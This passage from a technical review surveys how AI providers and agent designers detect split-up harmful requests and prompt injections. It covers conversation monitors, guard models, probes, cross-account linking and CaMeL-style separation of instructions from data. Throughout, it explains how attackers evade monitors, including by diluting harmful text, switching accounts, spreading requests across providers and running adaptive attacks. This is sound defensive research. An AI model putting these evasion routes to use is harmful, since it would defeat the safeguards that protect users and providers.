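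Watching actions gives a monitor no advantage when the user wants only information, as in Brown and colleagues' tests, because the model takes no action that could reveal the purpose. The benchmark doesn't cover this case.

Mixing harmless requests into the attack made little difference to detection. The researchers inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average conversation from 30 to 42 messages. On Gemma 4, the monitors caught one to five percentage points fewer of these attacks, and their AUC changed by at most 0.012.

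### Judging the content or the action

On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.521, hardly better than guessing. When Pramod and colleagues gave the same model the same conversations but asked it to judge the agent's current action, the AUC rose to 0.985. The same change raised the AUC of another model, Qwen3.6, from 0.685 to 0.992.

The score is low partly because of how the benchmark defines a harmless case. Every conversation in the injection test contains a planted instruction, and the "harmless" ones are those in which the agent ignored it. A monitor that noticed the instruction every time would flag every conversation and score no better than chance. The monitor that scored 0.521 may therefore have seen the injections, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had obeyed them, which the operator needs to know to decide whether to stop the agent.

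Guard models also did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard 4's AUC was 0.913 on decomposition attacks and 0.803 on injections, and Qwen3Guard's was 0.897 and 0.634. An agent that emails a document to the wrong person may produce no harmful content for a guard model to detect. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour didn't improve its result on injections.

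To judge an action well, the monitor still needs the conversation, which shows who asked for the action. With at most 10% false alarms, the monitor that read only single messages missed 18.5% of the successful injections, and the one that judged actions in context missed 0.3%. On decomposition attacks, asking about actions instead of purpose lowered the AUC by only 0.008. Judging actions in context is therefore the better choice for a monitor that has to cover both kinds of attack on an agent.

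### Did the flag come at the right moment?

An agent can't take back an email it has sent, so Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag fell inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it makes the tool call that achieves the overall goal. In one conversation of 72 messages, numbered from zero, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14, while the agent is still preparing, counts as too early, and one at message 71 counts as too late.

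For injections, the window is usually only two messages long, and the monitor that judged actions in context put its first flag inside it 95% of the time. The monitors did much worse on decomposition attacks, even though the typical window there is ten messages long. The monitor that picked out quotations was the best of the four, with its first flag inside the window in 49.5% of the attacks. The rate was 43% for the monitor that judged actions in context, 33% for the single-message monitor and 17% for the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks. Some monitors on other models did slightly better, but none got far above half.

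Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave each monitor its best result on the test. When they set thresholds in advance, using 58 separate harmless conversations, the quotation monitor flagged within the window 38% of the time and the single-message monitor stayed at 33%, but the monitor that judged actions in context fell to 21%. Reading more helped the monitors detect attacks but didn't reliably help them flag the right moment.

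Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many of them were reasonable. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive document, which the researchers don't count as harmful until the agent uses what it prepared. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a mistake. The monitor that judged the tasks' purpose often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers let it flag only the agent's messages, it flagged within the window 41% of the time instead of 17%.

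An early flag during the preparation is useful if it only makes the system watch more closely, but it is a failure if it stops the agent, because a user with a legitimate job then loses their work over a suspicion. The start of the window is also somewhat uncertain, since a language model chose it. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the conversations, it picked the same message in 27.

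### Flags when the agent refused

The researchers also took harmful conversations and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. The monitor that judged the tasks' purpose flagged 95% of these conversations and rated the refusals 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion on average. A refusal often explains why the requests look like fraud or harassment, and the monitor apparently treated that explanation as confirmation. The monitor that judged actions in context hardly ever flagged the refusal itself, but it flagged 47% of the conversations because of something earlier. The single-message monitor flagged 28% of the conversations.

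Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor whose job is to stop the agent, since there is nothing left to stop and a human reviewer may waste time on the case. But the user was attempting an attack, and a provider looking for abusive accounts would want to know. A provider may therefore need to record attempts and harmful actions separately.

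### The cost of rereading

A monitor that rereads the conversation after every message reads far more text than one that reads each message once. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, it reads 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. With 300 messages, it reads about 150 times as much as the single-message monitor. A monitor can reduce this computation by storing earlier work, as Anthropic's system does, or by skipping some messages.

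Having the monitor reason at length before giving a score was a poor use of money in this benchmark. On decomposition attacks, Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much text when it reasoned this way, and its AUC fell slightly. Gemma 4's AUC rose by at most 0.036.

### Do long texts weaken monitors?

The conversations in the benchmark are short compared with a day's work by a coding agent. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 versions of open guard models on harmful passages surrounded by harmless text from Wikipedia. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average catch rate fell from 76% to 25%. The models did not flag harmless text more often as the length grew. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's catch rate fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard's fell from 86% to almost zero, partly because many of its replies no longer contained a readable verdict.

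To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. The catch rate then fell much less, from 85% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text. In the six models they examined closely, attention to the passage (the weight a model gives it when producing a verdict) fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Catch rates also fell when the surrounding text was chat, program code or Chinese.

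Chen and colleagues recovered much of the loss by checking the whole text first and then, if the model found nothing, checking it again in pieces of 64 to 512 words. On their main test, this raised the average score of six models from 65 to 82 out of 100, on a measure that combines catches and false alarms. The second check is span-level monitoring again. It worked because the harmful passage was in one place, and it wouldn't connect fragments thousands of words apart. A monitor for long conversations probably needs to check both individual pieces, to find harmful passages buried in other text, and the whole conversation, to find harm spread across it.

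Dilution can also affect activation probes. Suppose a probe gives each token a score from 0 to 1 and then takes the average. Ten harmful tokens that each score 1 produce an average of 0.1 among 90 harmless tokens that score 0, but only 0.001 among 9,990. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing types of probe trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. Training on long texts would have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. They instead designed probes that keep the highest scores from single tokens or short stretches of about ten, so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute them.

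These probes handled long texts better. Combined with a language model that judged the uncertain cases, they made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margin of error was wide. Google has since used the results to deploy probes in Gemini. The main experiments covered only prompts about cyberattacks. A probe that keeps only the highest scores could also miss a split attack if the evidence consists of several weak clues that an average or a running total would catch.

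### Probes that remember

A probe can also carry information forward from one token to the next, which makes it a stateful monitor. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe at Reflection AI and trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' conversations (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set, it caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read each piece together with the text before it, caught 72.7%.

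Both monitors had access to the earlier conversation, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure the value of context. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the test, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one attempt at each piece. On single requests outside a conversation, the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

The probe's memory seems to have helped mainly with locating the harmful part of a conversation. The probe was about as good as the other leading probes at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. Probes trained with a label for each piece were better at locating harm, while those trained with one label per conversation were better at detecting its presence. This fits the harm-window results, in which monitors with similar detection scores differed widely in their timing.

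Every monitor in the study did worse as the preceding text grew longer, though the probe stayed ahead. Length may not be the only cause, because longer conversations also had different content. Only 29 of those conversations went beyond 128,000 tokens. The probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of which were as long as a million tokens. It slowed the system's output by 0.6% when it had a graphics processor to itself, but that required five processors instead of four. When it shared one of the four, it slowed output by about 5% under the heaviest load tested.

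### Attackers who can't respond

Most of these tests used fixed attacks. Pramod and colleagues tried a limited adaptive attack, in which Gemma rewrote conversations that a monitor had caught, with up to five tries and an explanation of each flag. Gemma got at most 5 of 40 past a monitor with the harm intact. But it could change only the agent's commentary and, for injections, the wording of the planted text. The better monitors judged the agent's actions, which Gemma couldn't change. A real attacker could try different requests until the agent took actions that looked more ordinary.

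Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against an unmonitored model. The probe would have cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attackers got no feedback from the probe, so they couldn't learn what it missed. Kramár and colleagues tested their monitors against adaptive attacks and report that their techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of those attacks.

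## Can a provider link requests across sessions and accounts?

A provider can link a user's requests if it can tell that they come from the same person, still has a record of the earlier ones, and received all of them. An attacker can get around this by changing accounts, waiting until the provider deletes its records, or taking some questions to another company. Attackers are also so rare among millions of users that most people a monitor flags may be innocent.

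### Recognising repeated queries

Researchers first studied this kind of monitoring on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photo can change it slightly, check the label, and try again. Each picture looks ordinary, but the attack needs thousands of nearly identical ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing each user's recent queries and comparing every new query with them (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019).

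Their monitor turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It then finds the 50 stored pictures closest to the new one and calculates their average distance from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

The standard attacks still succeeded eventually, so the researchers counted how many accounts an attacker would need. One attack took about 14,700 queries and set off the monitor 288 times, or once every 51 queries. That is about as often as the monitor can be set off, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The most effective attack designed to evade the monitor still set it off 97 times on average for each mislabelled picture. Keeping a user's last 10,000 queries would have cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent a month.

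Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, consider this defence trivially easy to break because fake accounts cost so little. *Blacklight* (2020) had already criticised it as vulnerable to attackers with several accounts. Blacklight's own monitor compares each query with those of all users, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. It refuses similar queries instead of banning the users who send them.

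Feng and colleagues then showed that an attacker can use a monitor's refusals and bans to learn how similar queries can be before it flags them. Attacks that used this information succeeded almost 100% of the time against four defences, including Blacklight, which had stopped every earlier attack the researchers tried. Two of the four compared queries across all accounts, so linking accounts wasn't enough to stop the attacks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had foreseen part of this problem and suggested waiting a random number of queries before banning a user.

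A later paper, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), also uses patterns in the sequence of the classifier's answers to detect attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate and describe how that rate trades off against false positives.

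Decomposition attacks are harder to recognise than these image attacks because the questions don't have to resemble each other. The monitor has to judge what the questions could achieve together.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues tested whether a provider could detect decomposition attacks. They first tried Llama Guard 3, a guard model that judged one prompt at a time. The harmful prompts were pieces of questions that strong models refuse, and the harmless ones were pieces of WMDP questions that models answer. The guard model had an AUC of 0.60 on these pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts, its AUC rose to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on the jailbreaks.

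This test was difficult because the harmless pieces also came from questions about potentially hazardous knowledge, so it was closer to telling an attacker from a biology student than from an average user. The labels also depended on the original question, so some pieces labelled harmful may have been harmless on their own.

The researchers next had the monitor judge users instead of prompts. In the simplest version, a rolling window, the monitor reads only the user's most recent prompts, for example the last 30. Each new prompt pushes out the oldest, so an attacker can hide a harmful prompt by asking enough harmless questions after it, which is another form of dilution.

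Their alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts however old they are:

1. The trained guard model gives every prompt a score for harmfulness.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts.
3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's further requests.

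Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, of which 20 were harmful. A rolling window of 30 prompts would contain one or two harmful ones on average. A buffer of the 30 prompts that the guard model scored highest would contain about six, if the guard model has an AUC of 0.76 and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The other 24 would be harmless prompts that happened to score high. The buffer therefore gives the second model more evidence of an attack, but honest users also look more suspicious because the model reads only their highest-scoring prompts.

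Giving the buffer to the trained Llama Guard raised its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but giving it to the larger Llama-3-70B raised that model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

Brown and colleagues also measured what share of the flags were correct when the monitor caught 90% of the harmful cases. For the monitor that judged single prompts, the share fell from 16% when one prompt in ten was harmful to 0.4% when one in 400 was. With the buffer, it stayed between 13% and 19%, even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. Dilution therefore affected the monitor much less with the buffer, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong. This share of wrong flags is labelled the false-positive rate in the paper's table, although it isn't the share of harmless users flagged. The researchers also say that mixing in harmless prompts could still raise false alarms considerably for every classifier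 they tested.

The buffer also depends on harmful prompts usually scoring higher than harmless ones. If an attacker's fragments were indistinguishable from normal traffic, as in Hu and Wang's theorem, the buffer would hold no more of them than a random sample of the user's history.

### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman propose recording what the model has supplied instead of what the user has asked. In their system, Magnet, experts list the components needed for each known attack. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks which components they contain. The system adds these to the user's list, never removes any, and flags the user once the list covers enough of one attack. Repeated requests and harmless sessions add nothing to the list.

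The researchers compared three monitors on 336 cases. One that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept the user's 20 most suspicious messages, much like Brown and colleagues' buffer, caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. For all three, about 95% of the flags were correct. So most of the improvement came from linking the sessions, and how the monitor summarised them made little difference.

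The summary mattered more when an attacker flooded the record with copies of one session to push out other evidence. With 25 copies, the catch rate fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor that kept 20 messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But with five to 15 copies, the monitor that kept 20 messages did about as well as Magnet or better.

The attacks in these tests had only two harmful goals, and Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already described. A list that never gets shorter can also cause false alarms for honest users. Suppose an attack has five components, and an honest programmer has a 5% chance of needing each one in any given month. The programmer would almost never need all five in the same month, but would have about an 18% chance of needing each of them at least once within two years. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms, but would also help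 an attacker who waits between requests.

### When the attacker changes accounts

Magnet and the buffer from Brown and colleagues both assume that an attacker uses one account. Isak and Dressman suggest also linking accounts by payment method, device, login token or internet address, which are harder to change than a username. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to open, for example by checking identities as banks do. They add that opening and switching between accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual.

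Such links can be wrong. Thousands of students may share their university's internet address, and a family may share a payment card. A monitor that treated each group as one person would combine questions that different people asked independently. The larger the group, the more likely its members are to have asked, between them, for every component of an attack.

A provider can also link accounts by the content of their requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested this on attacks in which one model divided a cybersecurity task among agents in different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The request joins the cluster of similar requests whose centre is nearest, or starts a new cluster if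 none is close enough.

The system stores each cluster's most suspicious requests, without duplicates. If a new request is suspicious enough, or several moderately suspicious ones are already in its cluster, a language model reads the new request together with the stored ones and decides whether to refuse it. Most requests skip this step, so the system adds hardly any delay for about 99% of the traffic. Comparing a request with the clusters' centres also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request.

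The researchers mixed the attacks with harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and interrupted 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, when each interrupted about 1.5% of the harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks, and the researchers say the system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

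Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the system, using 1,159 user IDs and with access to its scores and clusters. They found that different wording could spread one attack over several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the system to reduce both problems. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused versions of the same jailbreak in different accounts. But they concede that an attacker who works hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

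Clustering helps most when the pieces resemble each other. If an attacker asks one question about accounting, another about printing and a third about postage, the requests will probably fall into three different clusters, each full of legitimate questions. Magnet could still connect them, but only if they came from one account and an expert had listed that combination.

### Linking accounts in practice

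Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that a provider can link thousands of accounts when the activity is large-scale and repetitive. The company says three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods, sent similar traffic and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses and other technical data to identify the companies, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms.

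The accounts were hard to shut down because the resellers behind them replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says a single prompt might look harmless, but the pattern became clear when versions of it arrived tens of thousands of times. An attacker who needs answers to only six questions doesn't produce that kind of repetition.

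Anthropic had found another network with *Clio* (2024), a system that groups conversations by topic. Claude extracts general features from each conversation, such as its subject and language. The system then clusters similar conversations, and Claude describes each cluster without private details. In September 2024, Clio revealed automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam meant to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company removed the accounts because of the pattern across them. At the time, Anthropic didn't use Clio's results to ban anyone automatically. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

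When Anthropic studies how people use Claude, it hides clusters with too few users or conversations because they might reveal something about an individual. A rare attack could easily fall into one of these clusters. For safety work, the company uses a different version of its analysis tool, Clio, whose results a small number of staff can trace to individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*.

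Anthropic can also examine one user's activity in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company monitors Claude when it operates a computer. A single click on a website doesn't show whether Claude is being used to test software or to fake clicks on advertisements. A language model therefore summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern with references to the original interactions.

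The report also rates how harmful the activity seems, which helps staff decide what to review. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others. The random sample matters because the model chose the cited interactions to support its conclusion. Staff compared individual summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough.

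Those percentages don't measure how well the method catches split attacks. A summary can include everything that seems important in one session but omit a detail that matters only alongside another session. Isak and Dressman make a similar objection to monitors that compress a user's history, because nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter.

OpenAI has published less about its methods. In 2026, it said it had made the safeguards for its Astra model better at using context from several conversations, as part of its protection against cyberattacks. It also looks for abuse after conversations end. Neither company has published a catch rate or a false-positive rate for detecting split attacks across real users' accounts.

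### Requests that go elsewhere

If an attacker divides the requests among several companies, each company has only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. If one company bans a group and shares its internet addresses, another can search its own records for them. But this works only after somebody has noticed the group. To recognise an attack from pieces that no company finds suspicious, the companies would have to compare their customers' requests, which would expose far more private data.

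Providers have no record of requests to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. If a weak local model does the openly harmful parts of a task, the provider can link only the harmless-looking requests it receives, and there will be fewer of those as local models improve.

### How many flagged users are malicious?

Suppose a service has 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them is malicious, and the monitor catches 90% of the malicious ones. Then there are 1,000 malicious users, and the monitor flags 900 of them. The table shows how many harmless users it also flags at different false-positive rates.

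| Harmless users wrongly flagged | Malicious users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 900 | about 5,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Banning everyone the monitor flags would remove about 111 innocent users for each attacker at a false-positive rate of 1%, and still between five and six at 0.05%. If each review took ten minutes, checking every flagged user would take about 17,000 hours at 1% and 1,000 hours at 0.05%.

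A second monitor can help. Suppose it examines the users flagged at the 0.05% rate, catches 90% of the attackers among them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That leaves 810 attackers and about 250 innocent users, so 76% of those left are malicious. But this assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both tend to flag people who ask about computer security, the second will correct far fewer of the first one's errors.

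The rates in this example are per user, whereas many studies measure false positives per prompt or per conversation. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' harder test, the system interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. If the errors were independent, someone with 50 harmless conversations would have about a 52% chance of being interrupted at least once. An interruption is less serious than a ban, but a provider that banned people after a single flag would soon lose many of its regular customers.

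### Researchers who look like attackers

False alarms affect some users more than others. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million users are security researchers, and the monitor wrongly flags 20% of them, or 4,000 people. If it wrongly flags only 1,000 of the remaining users, its overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%, and a provider that checked only that rate wouldn't notice how many researchers were flagged.

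Anthropic found a milder version of this problem when it used Clio to check its other classifiers, which sometimes wrongly flagged programming questions about security, networks or web scraping as attempted hacking. Monitoring across many sessions could make such errors more common, because a researcher's whole history may concern attacks even if each question has an innocent purpose.

Providers can verify researchers and give them more freedom, but attackers will try to get the same status. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, and it has made verification stricter for all three. Stricter checks are hardest on students and independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. The checks also only confirm a person's identity and can't show what that person will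 do with the answers.

### Privacy and stored conversations

To link requests over time, a provider has to keep some information about the earlier ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's monitor stores short numerical descriptions instead of the pictures, partly because keeping users' data longer than necessary is a privacy risk. Magnet's list could be even shorter, with one yes-or-no entry for each component, but even a short list that marks someone as halfway to an attack is sensitive. Keeping less information also makes it harder for a reviewer to check whether a flag was right, or for a user to challenge it.

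Many businesses don't want an AI company to store their conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, while keeping its promise not to retain customers' data.

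Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic changed course in September after businesses objected that the rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automatic monitoring with the option to store the data in a cloud service that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, with its standard policies applying in the meantime.

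Both systems limit what the companies' employees can read, but software still has to process the conversations to judge them. They may make it harder to investigate an attack that the software missed, since staff can't easily search the original requests. If each business's data stays in its own cloud, the provider can't connect two customers' requests unless some information about the requests leaves those clouds.

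### Would rules like those for banks help?

US banks already link small events that look harmless on their own. They add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, report totals above $10,000, and watch over longer periods for structuring, which is splitting transactions to avoid being reported. AI providers could adopt parts of this system, but banks have several advantages.

Banks must verify their customers' identities, whereas some attackers have opened chatbot accounts with temporary email addresses. Cash also has a common unit, so two deposits of $6,000 always make $12,000. Two harmless answers may be useless together, or one may supply exactly what the other lacked. A law could set a dollar limit without anyone having to judge what the customer intends to do with the cash, but no similar number exists for knowledge.

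Banks send their reports to FinCEN, which can compare them across banks. A similar office for AI companies could connect requests that an attacker had split among them. It would also hold records of what people had asked about their health, work and private lives, and a leak or misuse of those records could harm far more people than the attacks the office was meant to prevent.

The banking rules also show how much work reporting can create. A law-abiding shop that deposits $10,500 in cash every working day can generate about 250 reports a year, unless it qualifies for an exemption. Someone has to file those reports, and investigators have to find the few useful ones among them. A higher threshold would spare the shop, but it would also make structuring easier. Someone with $90,000 might make ten deposits of $9,000 under a $10,000 threshold, but only five of $18,000 under a $20,000 threshold.

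An AI provider that reported every suspicious user would have the same problem on a larger scale. At the 1% false-positive rate in the example above, it would report more than 100,000 users to the authorities, over 99% of them innocent. A bank can state exactly how much cash a customer deposited, but an AI provider would often report only that a language model flagged someone's questions as suspicious.

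## What protects a system when the monitor misses the attack?

An agent that has no way to send money can't be tricked into sending it, even if no monitor notices the trick. Several defences use this idea to limit what an agent can do after reading malicious text, even if nothing detects that text. Most come from research on prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider and the user is trusted. They help much less against a user who splits up a harmful task, because an agent is supposed to do what its user asks.

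### Keeping instructions apart from data

The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. The planner reads the user's request but never the emails, files or web pages that the agent fetches. The reader handles that outside material but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, connects the two and makes all the tool calls.

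Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in this week's emails and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m.

1. The planner turns the request into a short program, which fetches the emails, has the reader find Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. The reader goes through the emails and returns one address. The interpreter stores it with a label showing that it came from outside text.
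4. Before sending the message, the interpreter applies a security rule to the tool, the address, the text and their labels. The rule allows the call or refuses it.

If one of the emails tells the agent to forward the user's passwords, the model reading it may be fooled, but the program uses that model's answer only as Bob's address. The program has no step that forwards passwords, and emails can't add steps to it.

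This guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker words or arranges the instruction, so it should also hold for an instruction scattered over ten emails. Splitting doesn't remove the labels. The rules in *CaMeLoT* give a value that draws on several sources the label of the least trusted one, so text assembled from fragments still counts as outside text. Hu and Wang's data-tracking monitor failed once the path of the data was no longer visible, but CaMeL's interpreter carries out every step itself, so it can track that path. This argument rests on CaMeL's design, and *Divide and Inject* didn't test its fragments against CaMeL.

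Training a model to keep instructions and data apart is a weaker form of separation. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, a small Llama model trained to treat one of its inputs only as data. Secrets still leaked in 32.5% of one set of attacks. A simple planner and reader, without the rest of CaMeL, stopped the leaks because the reader never had access to the secret.

### The cost in completed tasks

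CaMeL's planner has to choose the steps without reading the data. That works for the message to Bob, but not when the user says "do what Anna asks in her email", because the steps then depend on an email the planner can't read.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects an agent's performance on tasks from *AgentDojo*. With no attack under way, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 57.6% of the tasks undefended and 38.0% with CaMeL. On Llama 3.3-70B, the figures were 59.8% and 37.0%. None of the four kinds of injection tested succeeded against CaMeL. Under one of these attacks, CaMeL raised the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 105 on Llama.

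During the attacks, the Gemini agent completed almost the same share of users' tasks with CaMeL (42.5%) as without it (42.7%), because the injections also distracted the undefended agent. *RTBAS* (2025), which also tracks where data may flow, reports that it stopped every targeted attack in *AgentDojo* with a loss of only 2% in completed tasks. That loss was measured under attack, so the comparable figure for CaMeL is its near-zero loss on Gemini during attacks.

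Better models would complete some of the tasks that fail under CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 harmless tasks, and it completed 49. In 22 others, the plan passed the security rules but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would probably do better on these. In at least 17, the rules blocked the plan, and a stronger planner can't always find another way to do the task. The researchers didn't run an undefended agent for comparison, so these figures don't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

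### What the separation leaves uncovered

Pramod and colleagues distinguish injections that give the agent a new task from those that feed it false data while it does the right task. CaMeL's planner stops the first kind. The second kind is harder to stop, because a planted email could contain a false address for Bob. A rule that refuses addresses from outside text would block it, but it would also block Bob's real address, which comes from the same emails. Someone has to decide for each tool whether it is worse to allow a harmful action or to block a legitimate one.

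If the user only wants a summary, there may be no tool call to check. A false claim split across two passages, like the ones Zhang and colleagues planted, could then pass through the reader into the answer.

CaMeL's rules also apply to one tool call at a time. They account for where the data came from, but they can't easily express a requirement about the whole sequence, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT adds a check of the complete plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan, which is a program, into a map of every path the program could take, then looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can try again.

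Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT can't check facts that are known only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file. It also checks one plan at a time, so it wouldn't connect tasks that a user had spread across separate sessions.

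In systems with several agents, labels that mark text as untrusted also protect the system only if agents pass them along with their messages. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an outsider plants an instruction in a database. The agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted data. But when the coordinator sends a message to an email agent, the email agent's planner reads the planted text as part of its instructions.

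*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which keeps features of the full language that make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

### Checking tool calls before they run

A simpler defence leaves the agent as it is and checks each action it proposes. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) blame successful attacks on agents having more access to tools than they need, and propose a system of rules to limit that access. A rule might let an agent read invoices but pay only companies on an approved list.

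A rule that restricts an agent's actions can work without detecting the injection, however many pieces it is split into, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the harmful action. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses a test from *AgentDojo* in which a bill tells the agent to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees blocks this payment, but it wouldn't stop an injection that made the agent pay a listed company twice. A fixed plan with only one payment step would prevent the second payment.

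In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a defence on an agent with working email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, all set up for the experiment. The defence combined a filter for incoming text with a gate that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. Without the defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. When the defence was used with GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal, and 1% of 899 harmless tool calls were interrupted.

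The attacks were whole instructions, and the researchers had tailored the defence to their own benchmark. They also report a combined result for the filter and the gate. A split instruction might get past the filter, and that result doesn't show how well the gate would protect the system on its own.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) also proposes withholding a tool until the task needs it, so that the agent can't attempt the action before then. *Unsafe Only in Combination* applies a similar idea to sets of abilities. For instance, an agent that has read a stranger's message and opened a private database might lose the ability to send data out. That would prevent a leak wherever the instruction came from, but the agent also couldn't answer a customer's email using the customer's own record.

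### Testing what caused an action

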